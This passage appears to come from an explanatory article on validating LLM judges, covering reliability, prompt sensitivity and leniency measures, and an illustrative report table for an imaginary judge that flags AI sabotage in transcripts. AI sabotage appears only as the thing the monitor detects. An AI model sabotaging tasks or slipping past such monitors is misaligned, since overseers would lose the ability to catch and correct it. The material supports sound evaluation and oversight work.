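No judge met both standards on every criterion. Judges that rated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their prompt variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Small changes sometimes helped. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogue, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut its prompt variation from 0.28 to 0.01, and switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised its reliability from 0.57 to 0.95.

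Choi and colleagues then compare judges with people. One statistic takes the gap in estimated quality between the judge's highest- and lowest-scored items and divides it by the same gap for people. The other, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the judge's distribution of estimates is from the human one. This distance doesn't depend on which item received which estimate, so a judge could match the human distribution perfectly while giving the severe estimates to the wrong transcripts.

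The distance may also miss leniency, although Choi and colleagues present it as a way to detect leniency. They appear to fit the model separately to the judge's scores and the human scores, assuming the same average quality each time. If a judge scored every item one point higher than people did, the fitted thresholds would shift and the quality estimates would stay the same. For a safety judge, fitting both sets of scores together and comparing thresholds would be more informative, because a higher threshold for a score of 7 leads to missed cases. This would still require enough severe transcripts to locate that threshold.

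### A report for one safety judge

The example below uses an imaginary judge that scores sabotage from 1 to 10 and flags scores of 7 or more. Its makers collected 300 severe transcripts from earlier tests and 1,000 random harmless ones from the two models they want to compare. Three people labelled each transcript.

| Line in the report | Example | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labelled cases | 300 from earlier tests, 1,000 from current models | Severe cases that are older or easier than those expected in use |
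| Severe cases caught | 270 of 300 (90%, interval 86% to 93%) | Missed sabotage that high overall agreement hides |
| Harmless cases flagged | 100 of 1,000 (10%, interval 8% to 12%) | A flood of false alarms when sabotage is rare |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate | 62% | Harmless transcripts among the highest scores |
| Average error where people give 7 or more | −0.9 points | Severe cases scored too low |
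| False-alarm rate for each model | 7% and 13% | A difference between models that comes from the judge |
| Flagged share and corrected rate in 10,000 new transcripts | 10.8% flagged, corrected to 1% (interval 0 to 3.3%) | False alarms reported as sabotage |
| Krippendorff's alpha among people, and with the judge replacing one | 0.72 and 0.70 | Unreliable human labels, or a judge worse than another rater |
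| Transcripts the judge could not assess | 12 of 1,300, counted as not flagged | Hard cases left out of the error rates |

The judge's false-alarm rates differ between the two models (7% and 13%), so comparing the models with this judge requires a separate correction for each. The single corrected rate of 1% is also valid only if the new transcripts come from the two models in equal numbers.
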